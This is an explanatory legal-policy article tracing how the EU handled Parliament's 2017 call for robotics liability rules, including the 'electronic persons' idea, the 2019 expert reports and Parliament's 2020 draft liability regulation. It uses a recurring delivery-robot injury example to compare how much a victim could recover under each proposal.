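# The EU's response to Mady Delvaux's 2017 robotics resolution and what became of it

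## What Parliament asked for in 2017 and how the Commission answered

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asking the European Commission to propose a law on robots, chiefly to settle who should pay when a robot causes damage. The resolution became known far beyond Brussels for the idea that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", with a legal status that makes them responsible for damage they cause. Humans and companies already have legal personality, meaning that they can hold legal rights or duties in their own name.

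The Commission, the EU's executive, is with few exceptions the only body that can propose EU legislation. The directly elected Parliament amends and adopts those proposals together with the Council, where the national governments sit. Parliament cannot introduce bills, but under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all its members may request a proposal from the Commission. Parliament acknowledged in its press release on the vote that the Commission could refuse but would have to give its reasons. The 2017 resolution was only a request, so it gave injured people no legal claim and imposed no duty on makers or operators of robots.

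Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through Parliament. Six other committees gave opinions. According to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in January 2015, which met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard scientists, lawyers and other interested parties.

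Sources differ on the final vote. Parliament's press release and news reports such as Insurance Journal (2017) gave 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its database of procedures, the Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The request was valid on either count, because Article 225 required a majority of Parliament's 751 seats, or 376 votes.

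### The requests

Parliament wanted a directive, a type of EU law that sets a result member states must achieve but lets them write the national rules for achieving it. It was to cover legal questions that robotics and AI could foreseeably raise in the following 10 to 15 years. Parliament also wanted common definitions, and described a "smart robot" as one that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings, adapts its behaviour to those surroundings, has at least a minor physical support, and is not biologically alive. Learning from experience was an optional criterion. Software without a body would have fallen outside this definition, although Parliament also wanted liability rules for artificial intelligence.

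Parliament wanted certain categories of robot listed on an EU-wide register, which a new European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence might run. The agency would also advise national and EU authorities, and would have its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts. Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction they carry out, including the logic that contributed to their decisions. It also wanted accident investigators to have access to source code and input data. These last two requests bear directly on compensation, because an injured person usually has to prove what went wrong inside a machine that someone else built.

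An annexed charter contained a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Designers, for instance, were to build in obvious kill switches. A commentator in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called the engineers' code the most important recommendation and regretted that most press reports had led with personhood instead.

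Members of Parliament struck out Delvaux's call for a debate on a universal basic income in case robots destroyed more jobs than they created. Insurance Journal reported that Delvaux complained afterwards that they had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market."

### Fault, strict liability and defective products

Fault-based liability is the ordinary rule in European private law. People must compensate others only for harm they cause carelessly or intentionally, so a pedestrian injured by a cyclist must normally show that the cyclist rode badly. Strict liability does not depend on fault. Legislators tend to impose it for things that are useful but dangerous even when used carefully, such as cars, whose keepers are strictly liable in many EU countries. Product liability is a manufacturer's strict liability for damage caused by a defect in its product. The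 EU harmonised it in 1985 with Directive 85/374/EEC, which required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Parliament argued that new rules were needed because learning machines could cause harm that existing liability rules did not cover. Fault requires a human who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and a defect is hard to prove when a robot left the factory in good order and later learned harmful behaviour from its surroundings. The resolution is not entirely consistent about the size of this gap. In one recital Parliament accepted that the existing rules on defective products and harmful conduct apply to damage by robots, but in the next it declared that "the traditional rules will not suffice" once a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they would not identify the party who must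 pay. Both statements can be true only if the gap is limited to cases in which nobody was careless and the victim cannot prove a defect.

Suppose a self-learning delivery robot injures a pedestrian on a pavement, causing a loss of €3 million, and nobody can show that anyone was careless. The pedestrian would recover nothing under fault-based liability. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer would owe her compensation if she proved a defect. But the directive gave manufacturers a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation, so the manufacturer could argue that the robot was sound when sold and learned the dangerous behaviour later. If that defence succeeded, the pedestrian and any health or social insurance she had would bear the loss.

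Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate two approaches to liability in depth. Under strict liability, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would need to prove only her damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. She could do that, but Parliament did not settle whom she should sue. Under the "risk management" approach, the liable person is the one who was able to minimise the risks and deal with their consequences. For a delivery robot, that is probably the company running the fleet, or the manufacturer if it still controls the software.

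In paragraph 56, Parliament also proposed that when several parties are responsible, their liability should depend on the instructions given to the robot and its degree of autonomy, so that the more a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the more liability its trainer should bear. It warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills the robot acquired by itself. The warning is sensible, but it makes the rule much less useful to the pedestrian, who was injured by a machine that was still teaching itself.

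Insurance offered a simpler route to compensation. In the annex, which set out what the directive should contain, Parliament recommended compulsory insurance, possibly with producers required to buy it, and a fund for cases without cover. The scheme was modelled on motor insurance, which covers the acts and failures of human drivers, whereas a robot policy would have to cover every potential responsibility in the chain. The insurer would then pay the €3 million, producers would pay premiums, and customers would pay slightly more for their deliveries.

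### The electronic person as one option of six

Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59, where Parliament asked the Commission to examine the implications of "all possible legal solutions" in its impact assessment. It gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot;
- (b) a compensation fund with a wider purpose than filling gaps in insurance;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to a fund or jointly insure the robot;
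- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between one-off and periodic contributions;
- (e) a registration number that lets anyone identify the fund behind a robot;
- (f) a specific legal status for robots "in the long run".

Under option (f), at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament did not ask for a law creating this status. The annex does not mention electronic persons, and in paragraph 56 Parliament placed responsibility, for the time being, "with a human and not a robot". *European Parliament Calls on Commission for a Robotics Framework* (Dent-Spargo, 2016) reported that the draft of May 2016 was less cautious and envisaged persons "with specific rights and obligations". The adopted version kept an obligation to make good damage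 but dropped the reference to rights.

Parliament did not specify how an electronic person would pay damages, but the other options in paragraph 59 suggest a method. The robot would have a number in the EU register, where anyone could look up its fund, the names of the contributors, and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property. The manufacturer, the owner or others would pay into the fund, either once when the robot went on the market or regularly during its working life. An injured pedestrian would sue the robot, in practice through whoever the law appointed to represent it, and the court would order payment from the fund. Because the robot earns nothing and owns only what people have set aside for it, humans and companies would pay in every version, and legal personality would change only which of them pay, when, and up to what amount.

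The idea conflicts with the rest of the resolution on how much a victim can recover. If the robot's fund holds €1 million and the electronic person alone is liable, the pedestrian goes without €2 million. Yet in paragraph 52 Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, the future law should in no way restrict the damages a victim may recover "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent". A statutory cap of €1 million on damages for injuries caused by robots would plainly contradict this if there were no cap for the same injury caused by a human courier.

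The case is less clear if the fund runs out of money. The pedestrian would then hold a judgment for the full €3 million against a debtor that has only a third of it, as can happen to people who sue a small limited company. This would satisfy the wording of paragraph 52 but defeat its purpose. To respect both, a legislator would have to keep some human or company liable for the missing €2 million, or make an insurer or a general fund cover it. The electronic person would then add little beyond a name for the account.

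Giving every robot its own fund would also be expensive. If each fund had to be large enough to pay this €3 million claim, a company with 1,000 delivery robots would have to set aside €3 billion. If the robots shared a fund and the fleet had one such accident in its lifetime, €3,000 per robot would be enough. A shared fund of this kind is a form of insurance, which does not require creating a new kind of legal person.

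Several members attacked the idea on the eve of the vote. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017) is the verbatim record of that debate, with each speech in its original language. The Czech liberal Dita Charanzová called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Jiří Pospíšil, also Czech, objected that European law, following Roman law, had recognised natural and legal persons for two thousand years, and that Parliament should not lightly add another kind. Marijana Petir of Croatia and Gilles Lebreton of France, from opposite ends of the chamber's right, both argued that a legal status for robots would release the people who make or use them from responsibility.

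Several speakers objected that robots are not human, but this is a weak argument because companies are legal persons without being human. The Austrian Socialist Evelyn Regner alluded to this in a question from the floor. Petir and Lebreton's point is harder to answer. Option (f) neither specifies nor rules out that the robot would be liable instead of its manufacturer, and the neighbouring option of limited liability for contributors makes that reading more plausible. Delvaux did not defend the idea in her opening speech. She began by saying that there was no question of treating robots as human beings, and on liability she named only strict liability and risk management. The members nevertheless kept option (f) in the text they adopted the next day.

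### The Commission's reply

Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, answered in the debate on behalf of Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner. He praised the report but did not promise a directive. He told members that EU law already applied to robots, and listed the Machinery Directive, the General Product Safety Directive and the new data protection regulation, among others. Most of the rules he listed concern how safe a product has to be and do not determine who compensates someone injured by a product that passed every test.

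Moedas conceded more on liability. He said the complexity of digital technologies made it particularly difficult to determine who is liable and to what extent. The Commission was consulting on the question, following a communication on the data economy a month earlier, and was evaluating the product liability directive in the light of new technologies. He said testing and experience would help it design a suitable framework, and that any legislation should be technologically neutral, a principle that is hard to reconcile with a special status for robots. He concluded that Parliament's proposals needed wider consultation and analysis "before we can draw conclusions, including on the possible legislative needs". He did not mention electronic persons either time he spoke that evening. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was surprised at how reserved the Commission was. He wanted a natural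 or legal person behind every decision of a robot, with no gaps in liability.

The Commission published its written answer on 16 May 2017, according to National Law Review. Parltrack, a public database of Parliament's work, lists it as SP(2017)310. The Commission offered to review existing legislation on product liability and machinery instead of proposing a directive on robots. It leaned towards an advisory body rather than the agency Parliament had suggested, and it doubted whether common definitions were needed. National Law Review also notes substantial funding for research and plans for certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars.

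The Commission answered only part of Parliament's broad request. Parliament had asked what new rules robots required, but the Commission proposed to find out first whether existing rules still worked. This made a considerable difference to the pedestrian, because an insurance scheme for autonomous cars would not obviously cover a delivery robot on a pavement. Her best hope was now a revision of the 1985 directive that would make a defect easier to prove.

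### The open letter and the 2018 strategy

The Commission was meanwhile preparing a general strategy on AI, and some academics feared it would revive the idea of legal personhood for robots. A law lecturer at the University of Artois warned colleagues that the strategy could include a legal personality for autonomous robots, in a message on the website of SIDO Lyon, a French technology fair. In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics from 14 countries opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission.

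The signatories argued that electronic personhood rested on an inflated estimate of what even the most advanced robots can do, and on a picture of robots drawn largely from science fiction. They also considered the available legal models. Basing a robot's status on that of a human being would give the robot human rights, which the signatories found incompatible with European fundamental rights. The company model would require humans behind the robot to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one person manages property for the benefit of another, would require a human trustee.

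The comparison with companies does not fully support the signatories' conclusion. A legislator could appoint a human representative for a robot's fund, as courts appoint administrators for estates, and option (f) does not exclude this. But the comparison does weaken the main attraction of electronic personhood, which was to provide a defendant when no responsible human can be found. If the law must name a human to represent every robot, it can as easily make that human, or the human's employer, liable.

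The Commission published the strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It had three aims: to strengthen Europe's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to secure an appropriate ethical and legal framework. Most of the money went to the first aim. The Commission raised its own research spending on AI to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, and wanted combined public and private investment in AI in the EU to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

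On liability, the Commission promised to publish two documents by mid-2019: guidance on interpreting the product liability directive and a report on possible gaps in the liability and safety rules. It did not propose compulsory insurance for robots or a compensation fund, and it did not mention electronic persons, and in 2018 the pedestrian's legal position was the same as before Delvaux began her work.

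### The High-Level Group

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to advise on ethics and policy. The group had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and its chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, dealt with the issues that the 2017 resolution had tried to cover in its charter on robotics. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. They were voluntary, like Parliament's code for engineers. They called for adequate redress when an AI system causes unjust harm, but did not create a legal right to it.

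In its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* of June 2019, the group urged policymakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots, with no exception for the long run or for the most sophisticated machines. It considered such a status fundamentally inconsistent with the principle of human agency, accountability and responsibility, and thought it would create a significant moral hazard. Moral hazard arises when people who control a risk do not bear its full cost. For example, a delivery company that can lose only the €1 million in its robot's fund has less reason to spend money on preventing a €3 million injury than one that would have to pay in full. The question of who should pay instead fell to a separate group of liability experts, which the Commission had also set up in 2018.

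## Why the 2019 expert report on liability rejected legal personality

The Commission created this second group, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, in March 2018 and split it into two formations. One dealt with the product liability directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had 16 members and looked at liability law more widely. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied cases such as autonomous cars, drones, smart homes and healthcare applications. It published its findings in November 2019 as *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*.

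The group was independent, and the Commission took no responsibility for its views. Its remit covered only liability outside contracts, such as a pedestrian's claim against a company she has never dealt with, and left out product safety rules. It could recommend changes to both national and EU law.

The experts, less alarmed than Parliament had been in 2017, concluded that member states' laws give victims of new technologies at least basic protection, but that the technologies' complexity, self-learning and limited predictability could make it harder to obtain compensation where it seems justified. They therefore recommended adjusting those laws and saw no need to give autonomous systems a legal personality.

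### The argument against a liable robot

The experts cited Parliament's option (f) and the 2018 open letter, and noted that legal personality for robots had been highly controversial even as a tentative idea. They pointed out that companies have long had only a limited set of rights and obligations, and that a robot could have fewer still. In theory, its personality could consist only of duties. The experts did not argue that a machine is by nature unfit to be a legal person.

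The experts' first reason for rejecting legal personality was that the harm caused by even fully autonomous machines can generally be traced to risks that the law can attribute to humans, companies or other existing legal persons. Where it cannot, they preferred new laws directed at individuals to a new category of person. Such laws might be needed if a robot taught itself something dangerous and nobody was careless, because no human would be liable unless a statute made them so.

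The other reasons concern money. A robot that had duties but no property could not pay a victim damages. Somebody would have to assign funds to it, which the experts thought would effectively cap liability. Based on experience with companies, they thought victims would then try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the robot, which they called "piercing the electronic veil". The robot would also have to be able to acquire its own assets, so legislators would need to settle its legal capacity and how it carries out transactions.

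The experts gave the example of a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents instead of its operator. Victims would receive compensation only if someone insured the car and paid the premiums, or if someone gave the car assets. The experts wrote "(who?)" after each "someone", since the law would have to decide who pays in any case. If the assets fell short, victims would have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the assets were enough to pay what victims would receive under existing liability and insurance rules, giving the car personality would be "a mere formality".

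The experts' objection that legal personality would cap liability is weaker than it looks. They noted in their chapter on insurance that strict liability statutes often contain caps, and that a cap can help make an unfamiliar risk insurable. They left open whether the strict liability they proposed should have one. If it were capped at €1 million, an injured pedestrian could recover no more from the operator than from an electronic person with €1 million, unless she could prove carelessness or a defect. The experts' question about who would fund the robot is a stronger objection, because the law can make that funder liable directly.

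The finding was also limited to liability, where the experts saw "currently no need" for legal personality. They took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board, and they mentioned ethical issues without discussing them. The High-Level Group's advice five months earlier had been much broader. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study by the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini, lists among its key findings that the expert groups of 2019 proposed electronic personhood for AI, but the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies stated the opposite in its eighth key finding.

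### The operator in place of the electronic person

The experts' main alternative was strict liability for the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from its operation. This liability would apply to technology that runs in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, judged by how often harm is likely and how severe it could be. The experts were thinking mainly of objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery robots. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify. Stationary surgical or industrial robots might not either, because contracts protect the patients and compensation schemes protect the factory staff. The experts justified strict liability on the grounds that people exposed to similar dangers should have similar claims, whether the danger comes from a car or a robot. They did not think a technology's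 novelty was a sufficient reason.

The group debated at length whether the owner or the producer should pay. As malfunctions replace human error as the main cause of accidents, the producer becomes able to prevent them most cheaply. But the owner decides when and where the machine runs, and would pay for a liable producer's insurance anyway, because the producer would add its cost to the price. The experts preferred to distinguish two kinds of operator. A frontend operator primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support, such as navigation data and software updates. Whichever operator has more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

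The experts wanted legislators to specify in advance which operator is liable, because a victim can hardly know how two companies divide control. For highly automated cars, they suggested that liability fall on the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk management approach. The operator's liability in the 2019 report combines the two, because it does not depend on fault and falls on the party best able to control the risk.

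The experts also developed Parliament's request for a "black box" in advanced robots. They wanted producers to build in logging where this is proportionate. It would be proportionate in cars, but not in an AI-equipped doll, because the doll would have to record children's conversations. If the logs do not exist, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption that they would have proved her point, and the other side would have to disprove it. An operator who has to pay only because the producer left out the logging function could recover the money from the producer.

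The experts were more cautious about insurance than Parliament, which had recommended making it compulsory. They thought compulsory insurance was suitable where harm is frequent or severe and operators are unlikely to be able to pay for it themselves. But insurers may refuse to cover a risk they have no past data on, and a duty to insure would then keep the technology off the market. The experts supported Parliament's idea of a fund for uninsured cases and wanted it to cover accidents involving unidentified machines too. They saw no need for the broader funds Parliament had listed as options if the liability rules worked properly. For people seriously injured through hacking, they suggested compensation like that for victims of violent crime.

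The experts' proposals on product liability were more specific than Parliament's. A producer would remain strictly liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it still controls updates, and would also be liable for failing to supply a necessary update. It would lose the "development risk defence", which protects producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. If proving the defect were disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim, the producer would have to prove that there was no defect.

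The experts added a rule for machines that replace human helpers. Employers are often liable for harm their staff cause, and a hospital should not escape that liability by using a surgical robot instead of a surgeon, even if it took every possible precaution. To judge whether a machine has "misbehaved", the group leaned towards using the standard for humans until machines do better, and then the performance of comparable machines on the market, but it did not reach a final conclusion.

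### The pedestrian's claim under the experts' rules

Without a cap on liability, the pedestrian would have recovered her €3 million under these rules. The experts give a delivery robot on a pavement as an example of a machine that calls for strict liability, so she would have to prove her damage and that the robot caused it, but she would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the delivery company chooses the routes and maintains the fleet, it pays as frontend operator. If the manufacturer has more control, through constant updates and remote support, it pays as backend operator. Either could insure itself and pass the premiums on in its prices. If the robot was defective, a delivery company that had paid could claim the money back from the manufacturer.

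The pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer for a defect. If the manufacturer still controlled the software updates, its defence that the robot was sound when sold would fail.

She would have more difficulty if the cause of the accident were in doubt. The experts discussed almost exactly this case, in which a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody knows why. The robot may have been defective, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded the machine. A hacker may also have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen. The experts wanted the retailer to disprove the causes within its own sphere if these were together significantly more likely than the others. Elsewhere in the chapter, they gave 50% as an example of a threshold. If the probability were 55%, the burden of proof might shift to the retailer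 under the 50% threshold but not under the "significantly more likely" test.

### Bertolini and Episcopo's objections

Two Italian legal scholars, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), accepted in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that rejecting personhood is probably right for many applications, but they opposed rejecting it in "general and apodictic terms". They agreed that machines are things, but thought it could still be useful to treat certain types of machine as legal persons, as the law treats companies. The machine would have an entry in a register, minimum capital and possibly insurance, and a victim would know at once whom to sue. Those who build and run the machine would hold shares in it, receive its income and bear its liabilities in proportion.

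The 2019 liability report does not support their further claim that the experts ruled this out by taking "a strict ontological perspective", that is, by looking only at what machines are. The experts compared robots with companies, and wrote that personality would make sense only if it helped legal systems to cope with new technology. Their main objections were about assets and caps. "Apodictic" is a fairer description of the key finding, which makes no exception for particular types of machine, although the experts softened it with "currently" when they explained it.

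Bertolini and Episcopo have a stronger argument when they say that legal personality would give victims a single defendant. In the example of the liable car, the experts compared only how much the victim receives, and ignored how hard it is to find out who owes it. A registered and fully funded car would be easier to sue than an unknown party among the producers, operators and owners. But a statute that names one operator as liable achieves the same, as the experts proposed for autonomous cars, and people who want to share a robot's income and risks can already form a company to own it. In their conclusions, Bertolini and Episcopo themselves preferred strict liability rules that clearly identify the responsible party.

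The critics made some stronger objections. They argued that strict liability should not depend on whether a machine runs in a public place, because a smart home device can set a house on fire and kill guests who never accepted the risk. The experts had exempted confined robots partly because patients and factory staff have other protection, but a guest may have none. The critics also complained that adding the operator as a possible defendant alongside the producer complicates litigation. The experts had allowed the liable parties to claim against each other afterwards, but that does not help a victim choose whom to sue.

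The critics expected companies to avoid the presumption by handing over the logged data, leaving the victim to pay an engineer to interpret it. The experts had partly anticipated this. They wanted the data in a readable format, and treated the victim's difficulty in interpreting it as a reason to ease her burden of proving causation. But a court would weigh that difficulty with several other factors, so she would have to sue before she knew whether it would help her.

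### What the Commission took up in February 2020

Just before the experts were due to present their findings to Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 9 January 2020, Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* predicted that the Commission might well ignore the calls for robot personality. On 19 February, the Commission published a report on safety and liability together with a White Paper on AI, which set out ideas for legislation and invited comments. Legal personality was not among the liability options on which the Commission asked for views.

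The Commission agreed with the experts that existing law could in principle cope, but that victims might sometimes go without compensation they should receive. It took up several of the experts' proposals, mostly as questions. It asked whether operators of AI with a "specific risk profile", such as package delivery robots, should be strictly liable, and whether to combine this with compulsory insurance, as with motor insurance. For all other AI, which it expected to be the large majority, it was considering whether to ease the victim's burden of proving causation and fault, and it noted the experts' concern about missing or withheld logs. It also suggested revisiting the directive's concept of "putting into circulation", since products may now change after they are sold. That could weaken a manufacturer's defence that its robot had no defect when it left the factory.

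The Commission did not adopt the experts' answer on who should be strictly liable. It wrote that the effect of this choice on AI development and uptake would need careful assessment. The pedestrian might gain a claim that did not depend on fault, but the Commission had not decided whom the claim would be against.

The European Commission's White Paper focused mainly on preventing harm. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, meaning AI used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as transport, and in a way that makes them likely. Each duty would fall on the party best placed to address the risk, such as the developer during design and the deployer during use. The experts had reasoned similarly about control, but the Commission expressly kept these duties separate from who pays for damage. Companies would also have to keep records of how they trained and tested their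 systems and provide them on request, "in particular for testing or inspection by competent authorities". The White Paper contained no presumption in favour of an injured person if those records were missing. The Commission invited comments until 19 May 2020.

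## How Parliament dropped electronic personhood in 2020

On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, and in two of them it rejected legal personality for AI systems. The rapporteur for the resolution on liability, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). It passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack. Like the 2017 resolution, it was a request to the Commission under Article 225, but this time Parliament attached a complete draft law. Parliament wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive.

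### Whether harm can be traced to a human

In paragraph 7 of the 2020 liability resolution, Parliament noted that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" because the harm they cause is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". In 2017 it had feared that the traditional rules would not identify who must pay once a robot could make its own decisions.

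In the same paragraph, Parliament still accepted that the opacity and autonomy of AI could make it very difficult or even impossible to trace a harmful action to a specific human input or design decision. But it now thought the law could avoid this problem by making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. A court can identify the company that sent out a delivery robot even though it may never find out why the robot swerved. The experts of 2019 had argued along the same lines. In the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), Voss likened the company deploying an AI system to "the owner of a car or a dangerous animal". The animal is the better comparison because it acts on its own, and its owner pays for the harm it causes without the animal being treated as a person.

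Voss (2020), in his May draft of *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, wrote that harm is "always" the result of someone's act, and did not mention personality in that paragraph. The adopted text says "nearly always" and adds the sentence on personality. These changes fit together badly, because a reason that holds only "nearly always" does not cover every case. A December 2019 entry in Stanford Law School's *Do AI Entities Need Rights?* (2019) had already raised this objection against the experts, arguing that for some advanced applications there may be no clear line from the harm to a human. Strict liability answers the objection where it applies, because the operator pays even if no human decision explains the accident, but Parliament wanted it only for high-risk systems.

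In Recital 6 of the draft law, Parliament said more bluntly that every reform should begin by making clear that AI has "neither legal personality nor human conscience" and exists only to serve people. Voss's draft already contained this sentence. But recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, and none of the draft law's 15 articles deals with AI's legal personality, so the draft law would not have prohibited electronic persons even if the EU had enacted it word for word.

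### Creators and ethics

Parliament gave a different reason in its resolution on intellectual property, for which the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné was rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), members opposed legal personality for AI because it could reduce human creators' motivation, and recommended that only natural or legal persons who created a work lawfully should hold rights in it. They adopted the resolution by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee stage, concluded that only humans should count as inventors.

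This argument is about machines owning property, but the electronic personhood proposed in 2017 was meant to make robots liable for damage. A robot could have a duty to pay damages without holding any copyright, so the effect on creators is no reason to reject option (f). The two issues are connected only indirectly, in that royalties would have given an AI system its own income, which could have gone toward damages.

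The third resolution, on ethics, passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). García del Blanco (2020), the Spanish Socialist who drafted it, did not mention legal personality for AI in the 150 paragraphs of the committee report of the same title or in the recitals of its draft regulation. He wanted developers, deployers and users to be responsible for injury under the existing liability rules, and in fields like healthcare he wanted final liability to rest with a human or an existing legal person, such as a company.

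The ethics resolution kept other parts of the 2017 programme in revised form. Parliament had proposed a voluntary code for engineers and a European agency in 2017. It now asked for binding obligations for high-risk AI, a supervisory authority in each member state and a European certificate of ethical compliance. The Commission or another EU body would coordinate the national authorities.

### The draft regulation on operators

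Parliament's draft liability law covered software as well as machines, whereas its 2017 definition of a "smart robot" had required a physical body. The draft divided AI systems into those listed as high-risk and all others. A system was high-risk if, when operating autonomously, it had a significant potential to harm people at random and beyond what they could reasonably expect. Parliament contrasted people on a public square, who do not know they are exposed, with patients who have agreed to an operation.

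| | Listed high-risk system | Any other AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Strict liability | Fault, with a rebuttable presumption against the operator |
| Operator's main defences | Force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event outside its control | Force majeure, or proof that it took due care |
| Ceiling for death or injury | €2 million | None in the draft; national law applies |
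| Ceiling for property damage, or serious immaterial harm with a proven economic loss | €1 million | None in the draft; national law applies |
| Time limit for death or injury | 30 years from the harm | National law |
| Time limit for property damage or immaterial harm | 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first | National law |
| Liability insurance | Compulsory | Not required by the draft |

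The experts had proposed holding the operator with more control strictly liable. Parliament's version made frontend and backend operators jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the whole sum from either without arguing over which had more control. The operators would then divide the sum according to how much control each had. A backend operator already classed as a producer under the 1985 directive would remain under that directive.

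Parliament left the list of high-risk systems blank. The Commission was to review it at least every six months and could add or remove systems without a new law. Parliament also wanted strict liability for any system that had repeatedly caused serious harm before the Commission assessed it. If the Commission later listed the system, the listing was to apply retroactively from the first such incident. The draft's articles contain neither rule. They make a new listing effective six months after its adoption, which conflicts with the retroactive listing Parliament wanted elsewhere in the resolution.

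Parliament wanted compulsory insurance to cover operators up to the ceilings, and it rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. Voss's draft had left it to the insurance market to develop suitable cover. But in the adopted text, Parliament warned that the market alone would probably produce disproportionately high premiums, and it asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies. In the recitals, Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as mass damage far above the ceilings or harm by a system not yet listed and therefore uninsured.

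### What the pedestrian would receive

It is uncertain whether the delivery robot would have been on the list. Voss named self-driving cars and parcel delivery drones as examples of high-risk systems, and a robot on a pavement, like them, endangers strangers who have not agreed to the risk.

If the robot is listed, the pedestrian has to prove her damage and that the robot caused it. The delivery company cannot defend itself by arguing that it was careful or that the robot acted autonomously. Its insurer pays €2 million, leaving €1 million of her loss uncovered. She can still try to recover the rest through a product liability claim against the manufacturer. If one company both builds and operates the robot, even this claim is doubtful, because the draft regulation would then prevail over the directive.

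She might not receive the full €2 million either. The draft lists medical costs, lost earnings and increased needs as compensation for injury, but does not mention pain and suffering. It also refers to the €1 million ceiling for these payments instead of the €2 million one, probably by mistake. If the same robot injured two pedestrians in one accident, they would have to share the €2 million. Parliament justified the low ceiling by saying that it concerned harm to "a single person", but the article on compensation applies it to all victims of the same operation together.

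If the robot is not listed, the pedestrian could receive the full €3 million or nothing. The court would presume that the delivery company was at fault unless it proved that it chose a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates, or that the robot was activated without its knowledge despite reasonable precautions. The company would probably succeed if it had complete records, and she would bear the whole loss. Without them, it would have to pay everything, since the ceilings apply only to listed systems. She could then receive €1 million more than if the robot were listed, even though Parliament considered unlisted robots less dangerous.

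If a hacker had altered the robot and could not be found or had no money, the draft would require the delivery company to pay her, even if the company had been careful.

The ceiling on damages for listed systems is hard to reconcile with Parliament's own principles. In 2017 Parliament opposed any limit on damages for personal injury merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, and in the 2020 recitals it wrote that victims need a right to "full compensation". In return for the ceiling, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot gets a claim that does not depend on fault, which she would normally not have against a human courier. That exchange is reasonable when nobody was careless. But the draft expressly preserves additional claims under contract and product liability law, among others, without mentioning ordinary fault-based claims. If it excluded them, a pedestrian injured by a carelessly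 run robot would receive less than one injured by a careless courier.

### How far Parliament reversed itself

In 2017 Parliament had only asked for a study of electronic persons, and its largest group, the EPP, had reservations from the start. In the EPP Group's *AI* (2017), a statement issued on the day of the vote, the Maltese member Therese Comodini Cachia said that robots "will not enjoy the same legal physical personality", meaning that of a human being. She added that "the various legal possibilities need to be explored" for liability. Her position was compatible with option (f), since an electronic person could have a much narrower status than a human.

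In 2020, the Parliament elected in 2019 rejected electronic personhood, which its predecessor had left as an open question. It found legal personality unnecessary for liability and undesirable for intellectual property, but did not argue that a machine could never be a legal person.

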